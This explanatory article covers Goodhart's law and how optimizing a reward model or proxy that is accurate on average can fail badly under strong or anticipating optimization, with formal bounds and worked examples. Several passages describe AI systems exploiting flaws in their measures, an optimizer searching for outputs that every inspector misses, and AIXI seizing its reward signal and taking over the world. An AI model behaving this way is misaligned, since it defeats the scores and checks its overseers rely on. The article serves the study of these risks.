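# From average-case to worst-case Goodhart when optimizers anticipate their measures

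## What does it mean for a measure to fail on average or in the worst case?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people optimize the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The same problem arises in hospitals and schools, and AI researchers study it because they train AI systems by optimizing scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it.

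One can judge a measure by its average error over the cases that ordinarily come up, or by its largest error. The two can differ enormously for the same measure. This difference matters in AI safety because, according to one argument, an optimizer that can model its own measure turns rare errors into its normal outcome.

### A goal and a measure

V is the goal, which is what the designers want but cannot completely write down or measure. U is the measure, or proxy, which is the score that people or machines optimize instead of V.

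In 2009 the New Zealand government told its hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Here U is the percentage of patients whose recorded stay meets the limit. V is harder to define. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on research into the policy, describes the aim as preventing inappropriately long waits, which is different from giving everyone a six-hour wait.

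Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals using records from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews. Patients benefited at first, with most of the improvement coming in the first 18 months. After that, U and V diverged. Staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", which meant recording patients as gone while they were still in the department. Hospitals also moved patients who were close to the limit into short-stay units, where the clock no longer ran. The records show traces of this. Among stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should fall on exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that about a third of English ambulance services had manually "corrected" their response times.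 They make the general point that the people who generate the data may change their behaviour once the data serve as a target.

In AI the measure is often a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human or machine judgements to score outputs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe. Judges compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. The network then learns to give each answer a number, such that the numbers predict the judges' choices:

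$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{U(y_1)}}{e^{U(y_1)} + e^{U(y_2)}}$$

A reward model is one kind of learned objective. Its scoring function, U, is whatever function the training happened to produce, and nobody wrote it by hand. Equal scores for two answers predict that judges will split evenly between them, and a lead of two points predicts that judges will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Developers use U to train a language model or to choose among its answers. V is the real quality of an answer, such as whether it is true and useful.

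### Four ways for the relationship to break

Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separated four mechanisms, with examples from basketball, and his later paper with Manheim worked them out in more detail.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure U equals the goal V plus noise, so choosing the option with the highest U selects for high noise as well as high V. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not have been as good.

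In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure U to values so extreme that its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.

In causal Goodhart, U and V correlate, but someone raises U by some means other than raising V. A person makes this mistake if they notice that basketball players are tall and take up the game to grow taller.

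In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals learns which measure, U, is in use and acts to make high values of U coincide with what it wants. For example, aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height.

Only adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, and causal Goodhart requires only an intervention by the person who relies on the measure. The variants also differ in how much harm they do. Garrabrant rates regressional Goodhart as the most benign, since the option with the highest U is still the best bet even if U overstates its value. In extremal Goodhart, selecting more strongly for U can lower V. In his mathematical example, U and V are correlated, but no point can lie beyond a certain distance from the centre. Someone draws samples and keeps the one with the highest U. Drawing more samples raises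 V at first, but with enough samples the chosen point lies at the edge, where U is at its maximum and V is close to zero.

The second agent in adversarial Goodhart need not be hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects, named after the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The bounty gave the breeders a reason to pursue the measure, and the paper models this by adding the regulator's measure to the agent's original goal. An AI system trained on a reward model is more like the breeders than a saboteur, because its designers supplied the incentive.

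### Two ways to count errors

Average-case error is the measure's expected error over a stated distribution D of inputs. With squared error the formula is

$$\text{average-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\big[(U(y) - V(y))^2\big]$$

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for reward models and takes D to be the answers a language model gives before any optimization against the reward model.

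This average means little without knowing D. Malik and colleagues built a new test for reward models out of mostly unseen human prompts, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the older test. The best model in their table picked the right answer, usually from four candidates, 84% of the time on average. That average includes 98% on spotting off-topic answers and 66% on checking precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter u. Accuracy is a cruder average than squared error, but it also depends on D, so a reported accuracy of 84% reflects the test set as much as the model.

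Worst-case error is the largest error over all the inputs that the optimizer can reach. If R is the set of those inputs,

$$\text{worst-case error} = \max_{y \in R} |U(y) - V(y)|$$

No distribution appears here, so an input counts in full however unlikely it was beforehand. The worst case depends on R, which depends on the optimizer as much as on the measure. New Zealand's six-hour rule stayed the same, but Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming rose at two hospitals after the hospitals opened larger short-stay facilities in 2011. The new beds gave them more ways to game the rule.

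The dangerous errors for optimization are those where U is far above V, because they lead the search to a bad output. Where U is far below V, the search misses a good output and loses only a little. A "flaw" will mean an input where U is far above V.

A measure can have a small average error and a large worst-case error. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and all but one in a million of a system's ordinary outputs should score 0.9 and do. The remaining output should score 0 but scores 1. The average squared error over ordinary behaviour is then one millionth. The worst-case error is 1, the largest possible, if the optimizer can reach the wrongly scored output, and zero if it cannot.

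### Three kinds of search

The simplest way to optimize a measure is to draw random samples and select the one that scores highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a language model, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model.

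Step-by-step improvement does change it. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Natural selection works similarly.

Both are blind searches, in which the score alone determines what survives and the process has no representation of how the score is produced. A blind search can still find a flaw in the measure, but it does so because a candidate that exploits the flaw turned up and scored well.

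The remaining kind of search uses a model of the measure to decide what to try, and an optimizer that searches this way is an anticipating optimizer. Managers at one of the New Zealand hospitals are a human example. The target was a percentage, so a hospital could raise its percentage by adding very short visits to the total. The managers counted patients who had been referred by family doctors and went straight to the short-stay unit as emergency visits. By 2012, 24% of the hospital's emergency patients had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes. Anyone who understood the formula could work out the effect in advance, without trial and error.

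Whether a search is blind or anticipating depends on what the optimizer represents, not on how strong it is. A blind search with a vast number of trials may optimize a measure further than an anticipating search with a poor model. The training method doesn't settle whether an optimizer anticipates its measure either. Reinforcement learning is a blind procedure, but the network it trains may come to contain a model of the measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how AI systems exploit their scores, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) interpret recent experiments as evidence that this happens, and that models can learn to treat the evaluator as an object distinct from the task.

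### How far a search has moved, and what it cost

In machine learning, a policy gives the probability of each output for each prompt. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the system's policy before anyone has optimized it against U, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the system then answers prompt x with output y. For a single prompt, we can drop the x and write $\pi_0(y)$ for the base policy and $\pi(y)$ for the policy after optimization.

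The density ratio compares the two for one output:

$$\text{density ratio} = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The density ratio is how many times more likely an output has become. If optimization makes the toy system produce its one-in-a-million flaw half the time, the flaw's density ratio is 500,000. Best-of-N sampling cannot reach this ratio with a modest N. It can only select an output that has been sampled, so it raises an output's probability at most N-fold. With a thousand samples, the flaw appears in at most about one run in a thousand. This limit applies only to selection. Step-by-step training can compound small increases over many rounds, and an anticipating optimizer may be able to construct an output without having to sample it by chance.

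KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, turns these ratios into one number for the whole policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the optimized policy's outputs. It is zero when nothing has changed. Because of the logarithm, very large ratios contribute only moderately. If the toy system produces the flaw half of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its KL divergence is about 6.2 with natural logarithms, even though the density ratio for the flaw is 500,000.

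For best-of-N sampling, researchers commonly calculate KL divergence with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 5.9 for a thousand samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this formula as an upper bound. The true value can be much smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which it never exceeds log 2, about 0.7, however many samples one draws. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard training method also uses KL divergence, maximizing the expected score minus a penalty proportional to the divergence from a reference policy.

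These quantities describe optimization pressure, that is, how far the search has moved outcomes away from those that occurred before. They do not show whether the move did any harm. For that one needs regret, the goal value lost in comparison with the best available policy, $\pi^*$:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[V(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[V(y)]$$

In the toy case, the best policy avoids the flaw and earns 0.9. The policy that produces the flaw half the time earns 0.45, so its regret is 0.45. But its average score under U has risen from 0.9 to 0.95, so a developer who watched only the score would conclude that training had worked.

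Regret depends on V, which designers cannot measure completely, so outside a worked example they can only estimate regret. Experimenters usually pick tasks where something more trustworthy than the reward model can stand in for V. For instance, Huang and colleagues checked answers to a set of school mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of its score from the reward model.

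## How does the argument get from rare errors to worst-case failure?

A low average error is reassuring when outputs arrive at random, because a random output is unlikely to be a flaw. Some AI safety researchers argue that this reassurance disappears once an optimizer can anticipate its measure. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The measure U is far above the goal V on only a few of the possible inputs.
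2. Optimization selects inputs with high U.
3. At least one flaw has a higher U than any input that is truly good.
4. An optimizer with a model of U can work out where such a flaw lies, however rarely the flaw turns up by chance.
5. Therefore the rarity of flaws gives no protection against that optimizer.

Whether a flaw outscores everything good depends on the particular measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which sorts the errors of reward models by their effect on training, states the condition exactly. If y* is the output with the highest goal value and y_bad is an output with a low one, then maximizing U can go wrong when

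$$U(y_{\text{bad}}) > U(y^*)$$

If the bad output scores below the best one, a search that finds the maximum won't select it, although the error may still slow training.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect a reward model's high scores to be unreliable. Strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data. Developers measured the reward model's average accuracy on other kinds of output, so that average is a poor guide to its accuracy on these.

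### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for the central idea. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, builds the idea from Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse, a result in decision analysis.

The article begins with auctions, where selecting the highest bid also selects for error, as in regressional Goodhart. If every bid is the item's true worth plus some random error, the winner has probably overestimated. The optimizer's curse extends this to any choice among uncertain options. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth $10, and their estimated values have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, with a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times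 in ten because their estimates vary much more.

Goodhart's Curse concerns an AI that maximizes U, a measure of human values V. Even if U is an unbiased estimate of V at each point, maximizing U selects points where U overestimates V. According to Arbital, the problem should grow as AI systems become more powerful, because a wider search has more chances to find an error.

Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) uses simpler mathematics to make a similar point, that selection can make a very unlikely outcome almost certain. A random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) But among a million such numbers, about 32 should exceed 4, so the largest almost certainly does.

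Garrabrant also shows that strong optimization can magnify a tiny mistake in the target. Suppose you draw numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and choose the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, your choice may be near either end, and changing the target to 0.501 makes little difference. With a million numbers, your choice will almost certainly be close to 1 for the first target and close to 0 for the second. He concludes that work on AI alignment needs some of a mathematician's precision. Ordinary experiments are good at distinguishing a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, but strong optimization can make the difference between 99.99% and 100% decisive.

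In a note to the post, Garrabrant adds that any optimization distorts small probabilities, not just adversarial optimization. His argument therefore also covers blind search, and the premise that the optimizer has a model of the measure is an addition to it.

### One candidate in a million

Suppose that an optimizer chooses among candidate plans and that one candidate in a million is a flaw, with a score of 10 and a true value of −100. The measure scores every other candidate correctly, and all of these scores are below 10. The average absolute error is then

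$$\mathbb{E}\,|U - V| = 10^{-6} \times |10 - (-100)| = 0.00011$$

By ordinary standards, this is an excellent measure. If the other candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correlation between U and V is about 0.99. A tester who checked 10,000 random candidates would have a 99% chance of finding no errors.

Because the flaw outscores everything else, best-of-N sampling selects a flaw whenever the sample contains one. The probability of this is

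$$P(\text{flaw}) = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

The results for different searches, with the same normal distribution of ordinary scores, are:

| Search | Chance of choosing a flaw | Average score (U) | Average true value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random pick | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best of a million | 63% | 8.1 | −61 |
| Optimizer that knows where a flaw lies | Near 100% | Near 10 | Near −100 |

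The measure is the same in every row, and so is its average error over the original candidates. A modest search that picks the best of 100 raises the true value by 2.5 at almost no risk. With these numbers, the true value keeps improving for a few thousand samples before the growing chance of a flaw outweighs the gains. Someone who tested only modest searches would conclude that optimizing this measure was safe.

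Real blind searches can show the same rise and fall. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a best-of-N sampling experiment that selected answers with a learned verifier, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct. The true score of the selected answers peaked at around 512 samples and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the verifier's scores were inflated. When the selector instead checked answers by executing them, the true score rose steadily to 0.83. The verifier's flaws must have been far more common than one in a million, because 2,048 samples would almost never include anything that rare.

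### What a model of the measure adds

Making flaws rarer still slows down a blind search. If developers reduced the rate of flaws a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the best of a million samples would be a flaw only 0.1% of the time. But an optimizer that knew the location of a remaining flaw would still choose it almost every time.

It is a strong assumption that an optimizer knows exactly where a flaw lies, but partial knowledge also makes flaws easier to find. Suppose the optimizer's model of the measure narrows the search to a region where one candidate in a thousand is a flaw. A thousand samples from that region then have the same 63% chance of including a flaw as a million samples from the whole set. Rarity therefore gives less protection the better the optimizer models the measure.

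Sometimes an optimizer can find a rare error from the definition of the measure alone. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes a talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for improving its compression of sensory data would do science and create art. Both activities reveal patterns that allow compression. But the AI could score much higher by arranging for something to encrypt a long stream of zeros and then reveal the key. The stream looks random until the key arrives, after which it compresses to almost nothing. Anyone could derive this plan by thinking about what the measure rewards, but would not find it by sampling ordinary scientific and artistic activity. The article adds that anyone who predicts what an optimizer will do implicitly claims that every other option scores lower.

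Anticipation also weakens independent checks. Suppose two inspectors each miss 1% of bad outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they miss one bad output in 10,000, as long as the outputs weren't chosen with the inspectors in mind. An optimizer that models both inspectors can search for a bad output that both will miss. Multiplying the two error rates then no longer gives the failure rate, which depends on whether such an output exists and whether the optimizer can find it.

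*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (Ben Pace, 2019) illustrates this with prisoners who work around a prison. If guards start watching office block 17, prisoners who planned to tunnel out there will do so from block 18 instead. The guards can now get better work out of the prisoners in block 17 but have not made an escape less likely.

Checks can share errors even if nobody is trying to evade them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies combining several reward models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Reward models that perform similarly on familiar data may disagree sharply about unfamiliar outputs, so combining them can help. But if all of them overrate the same output, combining their scores doesn't remove the error, and a search with a limited budget can exploit it. The paper reports that ensembles hold up better under optimization when their members were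 pretrained separately than when they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. Developers need information from outside the ensemble to estimate the risk of a shared error, since agreement among the members can't reveal it.

The optimizer's own uncertainty is another possible check. An AI could track how unsure it is about the goal and avoid actions that might be very bad. Arbital objects that a wide search would select bad actions that the AI is wrongly confident are good. In its example, designers define human values by reference to human brains but get the definition wrong, so the best action under it is to give people heroin. At first the AI knows little about brains, and it treats human protests as evidence about what it should do. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain of what the definition implies. It then stops treating protests as evidence and loses the caution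 that had kept people safe.

Finally, fixing flaws one at a time helps less when an optimizer anticipates its measure. Imagine a measure with 100 equally common flaws, and developers who remove one each time they see a failure. If outputs are random, each repair prevents about 1% of the original failures. But an optimizer that can find any of the flaws will fail almost every time until developers have removed every flaw that lets a bad output outscore the good ones.

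The article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern. If designers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it to administer heroin, it may find another drug with much the same effect. Stuart Armstrong explains in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the AI tried the forbidden behaviour because that behaviour scored highly, so it will often turn to the closest behaviour the ban allows.

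In an exchange that Pace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding terms to the objective to prevent unforeseen bad behaviour. Pace replies that patching one flaw and then relaxing assumes that no powerful optimizer will look for similar ones. Whether Pace is right depends on the setting. *Nearest unblocked strategy* lists three conditions for the problem to recur: the system conducts a search, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the alternatives, and the designers have not specified exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a programmer who wants to keep an AI out of the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is a disguised centre.

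### Indifferent and hostile optimizers

The phrase "worst-case failure" suggests an optimizer that tries to do as much damage as possible. Nothing in the argument requires one. An indifferent optimizer chooses the input with the highest U and gives V no weight at all. A hostile optimizer chooses the input with the lowest V:

$$y_{\text{indifferent}} = \arg\max_y U(y), \qquad y_{\text{hostile}} = \arg\min_y V(y)$$

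These can be very different inputs. If the example also included a plan with a score of 9 and a true value of −10,000, the worst-case error would be 10,009, but an indifferent optimizer would still choose the plan that scores 10, where the error is 110. A hostile optimizer would choose the new plan. It might also choose a terrible plan that the measure had scored correctly, which an indifferent optimizer would never choose. And if the measure overrated the highest-scoring input only slightly, an indifferent optimizer would do little harm, however serious the measure's flaws elsewhere.

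Indifference alone therefore implies the error at the highest score. The worst-case error is a limit that this error may or may not approach.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky draws a related distinction between extinction and outcomes worse than death. He thinks most simple goals would lead a sufficiently powerful AI to rearrange the world in a way that "merely kills us". An outcome worse than death is "a much smaller target", because the AI would have to identify the states that people most want to avoid. He therefore advises against giving an early advanced AI a complete description of human values. If a system represents V in full, reversing a single sign could make it minimize V.

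*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a small accident of this kind. While a language model was being trained on human preferences, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model then produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output", although reversing a reward would usually produce incoherent text. The training had a representation of what people liked and disliked, and the bug made it steer the model toward what they disliked.

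Such cases require an optimizer that works against V, and rare errors in a measure don't produce one by themselves. But an optimizer that is indifferent to V can still do serious harm when the stakes are high. *AI safety mindset* discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximizes a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control this signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal, even if it had to take over the world first. AIXI would act against people in this scenario only because they stood in the way of more reward.

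### What the argument leaves to evidence

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but some of them won't be true of every system. One open question is whether the highest scores come from flaws in the measure. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse "in a convincing way", and it credits Garrabrant with a counterexample. If the proxy U and the true value V are jointly normal and positively correlated, only the benign regressional effect appears, and the option with the highest U remains the best bet.

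*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the outcome of optimization to how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. When extreme values of the goal are more common, stronger optimization remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. Formal theorems make this precise, but a developer can't use them to determine which case a particular reward model falls into.

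The number of adjustable parts in the input may also matter. A reader's comment on Arbital's article compares Goodhart's Curse to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. An image has many pixels, so there are many ways to raise a network's score without adding what the score is meant to detect. Garrabrant's counterexample has only two quantities and doesn't allow this. On this view, learned measures of text, images and plans should commonly have flaws that let a bad input outscore every good one.

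Whether an AI system anticipates its measure is a separate empirical question. The system may be too weak to model the measure well, or may find only flaws that developers would notice. Some researchers also deny that an agent would look for flaws in its own values, even if it understood those values perfectly.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a comment on Pace's post that developers could aim to avoid creating powerful adversarial optimizers in the first place, for instance by detecting them before they arise. Nothing would then be working against the detector, so it would need a very low failure rate but would not have to withstand every possible attack. Shah's suggestion depends on AI capabilities improving gradually, and he says he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

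## What has been proved about optimizing a measure that is right on average?

Optimizing a measure is safe if its error is always small, even when the optimizer understands the measure perfectly. If the measure is only right on average, this guarantee weakens as the optimizer moves away from the outputs included in the average. Both proofs take only a few lines of algebra. Other theorems describe when optimizing the measure causes a loss, how large the loss can get, and how much information designers would need to prevent it.

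### From the largest error to the average error

Suppose that U and V never differ by more than ε. Let ŷ be the output with the highest U and y* the output with the highest V. The loss from choosing ŷ instead of y* splits into three parts:

$$V(y^*) - V(\hat{y}) = \big[V(y^*) - U(y^*)\big] + \big[U(y^*) - U(\hat{y})\big] + \big[U(\hat{y}) - V(\hat{y})\big]$$

The outer brackets are errors of the measure, so each is at most ε. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no output has a higher U than ŷ. The loss is therefore at most 2ε. It can reach this limit if the measure underrates the best output by ε and overrates a worse one by ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, outputs worth 0.9 and 0.7 can both score 0.8. A stronger optimizer or a better model of U does not change the bound, because the error on every output is at most ε.

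Now suppose that only the average error under the base policy is known:

$$\bar{\varepsilon} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\,|U(y) - V(y)|$$

A different policy π produces some outputs more often than the base policy does, and its average error weights each output by the density ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,|U(y) - V(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,|U(y) - V(y)|\right] \le C_\pi\,\bar{\varepsilon}$$

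Here C_π is the largest density ratio of any output under π. The three-part argument then works as before. If the optimized policy π̂ has an average score at least as high as that of the best policy π*, then

$$\text{regret}(\hat{\pi}) \le (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat{\pi}})\,\bar{\varepsilon}$$

A sum of two density ratios replaces the 2 in the original bound. If both policies match the base policy, both ratios are 1 and the bound is 2ε̄. If the optimized policy produces something that the base policy never produces, its ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

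The bound can be close to the actual regret. In the toy system with one flaw per million outputs, the average absolute error is one millionth. The policy that produces the flaw half the time has a density ratio of 500,000, so the bound on its regret is about 0.5, while its actual regret is 0.45.

For best-of-N sampling the density ratio is at most N, so the method can do worse than the base policy by at most (N + 1)ε̄. The measure whose one-in-a-million flaws are worth −100 has an average error of 0.00011, so the average loss is at most 0.011 for the best of 100 samples and at most 110 for the best of a million, where the expected loss was 61.

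These bounds depend only on the resulting policy, so they apply both to blind search and to optimizers that anticipate their measures. Anticipation matters because it can produce large density ratios without the vast number of samples best-of-N would need.

Researchers often use the average squared error together with an average density ratio, which they call coverage. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines the coverage coefficient between two policies in this way. A standard inequality then gives

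$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,|U - V| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(U - V)^2\big]}$$

Recent theorems about reward models have the same structure. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret from training with a KL penalty on a reward that developers have corrected with extra labels. The bound depends on the error that remains on the labelled distribution and on a coverage factor. If scores are bounded, the error term is bounded too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that no learning method can prevent poor coverage from amplifying error on the hardest problems with a given average squared error and coverage budget, though easier problems may allow smaller losses. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) instead bounds the regret of best-of-N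 sampling in terms of the reward model's largest error, which developers usually don't know.

Developers could in principle avoid the problem by making the average error ε̄ small enough, if the base policy gives every output a probability of at least p. An error of size δ then adds at least pδ to the average, so no error can exceed ε̄/p. But this works only if developers choose the target for ε̄ after they know p. For any fixed positive target, there is some distribution under which a serious flaw is so rare that the average error still meets the target.

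For language models, p is extremely small. If a model chooses each word from 50,000 options, there are about 10^470 possible hundred-word answers, so at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less. No feasible test could show that the average error is small enough to rule out a flaw in the measure on that answer.

### When further selection helps, stops helping or harms

The density-ratio bound limits the loss, but predicting the loss requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure U as the goal V plus an error ξ. They keep only the outputs with the highest U and study what happens to V as the selection becomes stricter. In most of their theorems, the error is independent of the goal.

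The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger. Suppose that V lies between 0 and 1 and that selection keeps only outputs with U above 100. An output worth 1 needs an error above 99 to pass, while an output worth 0 needs an error above 100. If errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, an error above 99 is about 485 million times likelier than an error above 100, so almost no outputs pass, but nearly all of those that do are good. If errors follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^−2.5, an error above 99 is only 2.5% likelier, so selection hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

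Suppose V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the exponential errors, the average V of the selected outputs rises to about 0.95 and stays there as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors, it rises, then falls, and eventually returns to 0.5, the average without selection. During the fall, U and V are negatively correlated among the selected outputs, so the worst of these outputs tend to have the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that an output with a low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and that power-law errors tend to overshoot by more when the error needed is larger.

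Independent errors of this kind can cancel the gains from selection, but they don't push V below its original average. Much larger losses require the error to depend on V. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is thicker where V is lower. As selection gets stronger, extreme scores come increasingly from outputs with very low V, and the average V of the selected outputs falls without limit.

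*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this work to errors that depend on the goal and names the outcomes. The effect is benign if U and V become uncorrelated among the selected outputs but V still approaches its maximum. It is weak if the average V stays below its maximum, and strong if V approaches its minimum. There is no Goodhart effect if U remains informative and V approaches its maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead use "strong" for any case in which the correlation becomes negative. The table uses the 2025 definitions.

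| Goal (V) | Error (U − V) | Average V as selection becomes stricter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with a smaller variance than the goal | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent of V | Levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent of V | Rises, then returns to 0.5 | Weak |
| Exponential, with a minimum of 0 | Power law, larger where V is low | Falls to 0 | Strong |
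| No minimum | Power law, with a thicker tail where V is low | Falls without limit | Strong |

The normal case remains benign even if the error and the goal are correlated. If the goal V has variance 1 and an independent error has variance 0.25, V rises on average by about 0.8 for every point added to a high threshold for U.

Thinner tails are not always safer. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, high errors go with low values of V, and a thinner tail makes V fall faster. When the threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, the average V is about 0.01 with a shape parameter of 3 and about 0.0001 with the thinner tail given by a shape parameter of 5.

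A harmful tail can also go unnoticed until selection is very strong. When the goal V and the error both follow power laws, the measure U becomes an almost perfect guide to V among the top scores if the error's tail is thinner than the goal's. If the error's tail is thicker, the correlation between U and V eventually becomes negative as selection gets stronger. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, this happens only when the selection keeps about one output in four million, so a developer who selected the best of a few thousand outputs would see no sign of it.

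They also give a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be when errors have thick tails. With a correlation of 0.99 between U and V, a user should select no fewer than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from cases where the goal is bounded, and it would be far too cautious for the power-law example, where problems start only under much stricter selection.

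El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants. The measure underestimated this effect, but its correlation with the goal was 0.8. Among 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the best had a true value of 56,539. The setting with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a true value of 986. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce large errors.

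All these results concern strong selection, and they hold even if the optimizer does not anticipate its measure. A blind search selects this way by keeping the outputs with the highest U, and Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they considered no adversarial player. Thin tails protect only by making large errors rare, so they give less protection against an optimizer that anticipates its measure.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that a measure leaves unconstrained. The theorems don't prove this, because they cover only particular families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are.

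### Measures that leave something out

A measure can have non-random errors because it omits something important, even if it is exactly right about everything it covers. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this case in 2020. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* restates their theorems and criticizes one of their conditions.

In the model, a state of the world consists of several features, and more of each feature is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum value, and the measure counts only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximizing the measure drives every omitted feature to its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the measure counts.

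Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Their true value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 of each.

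A measure like this can have an average error close to zero. If beauty is close to 3 in every ordinary state, "happiness plus 3" predicts the true value almost perfectly in those states. But maximizing this measure is the same as maximizing happiness alone, which here moves beauty away from 3. In the final state, the measure gives 7.25 when the true value is 4.25.

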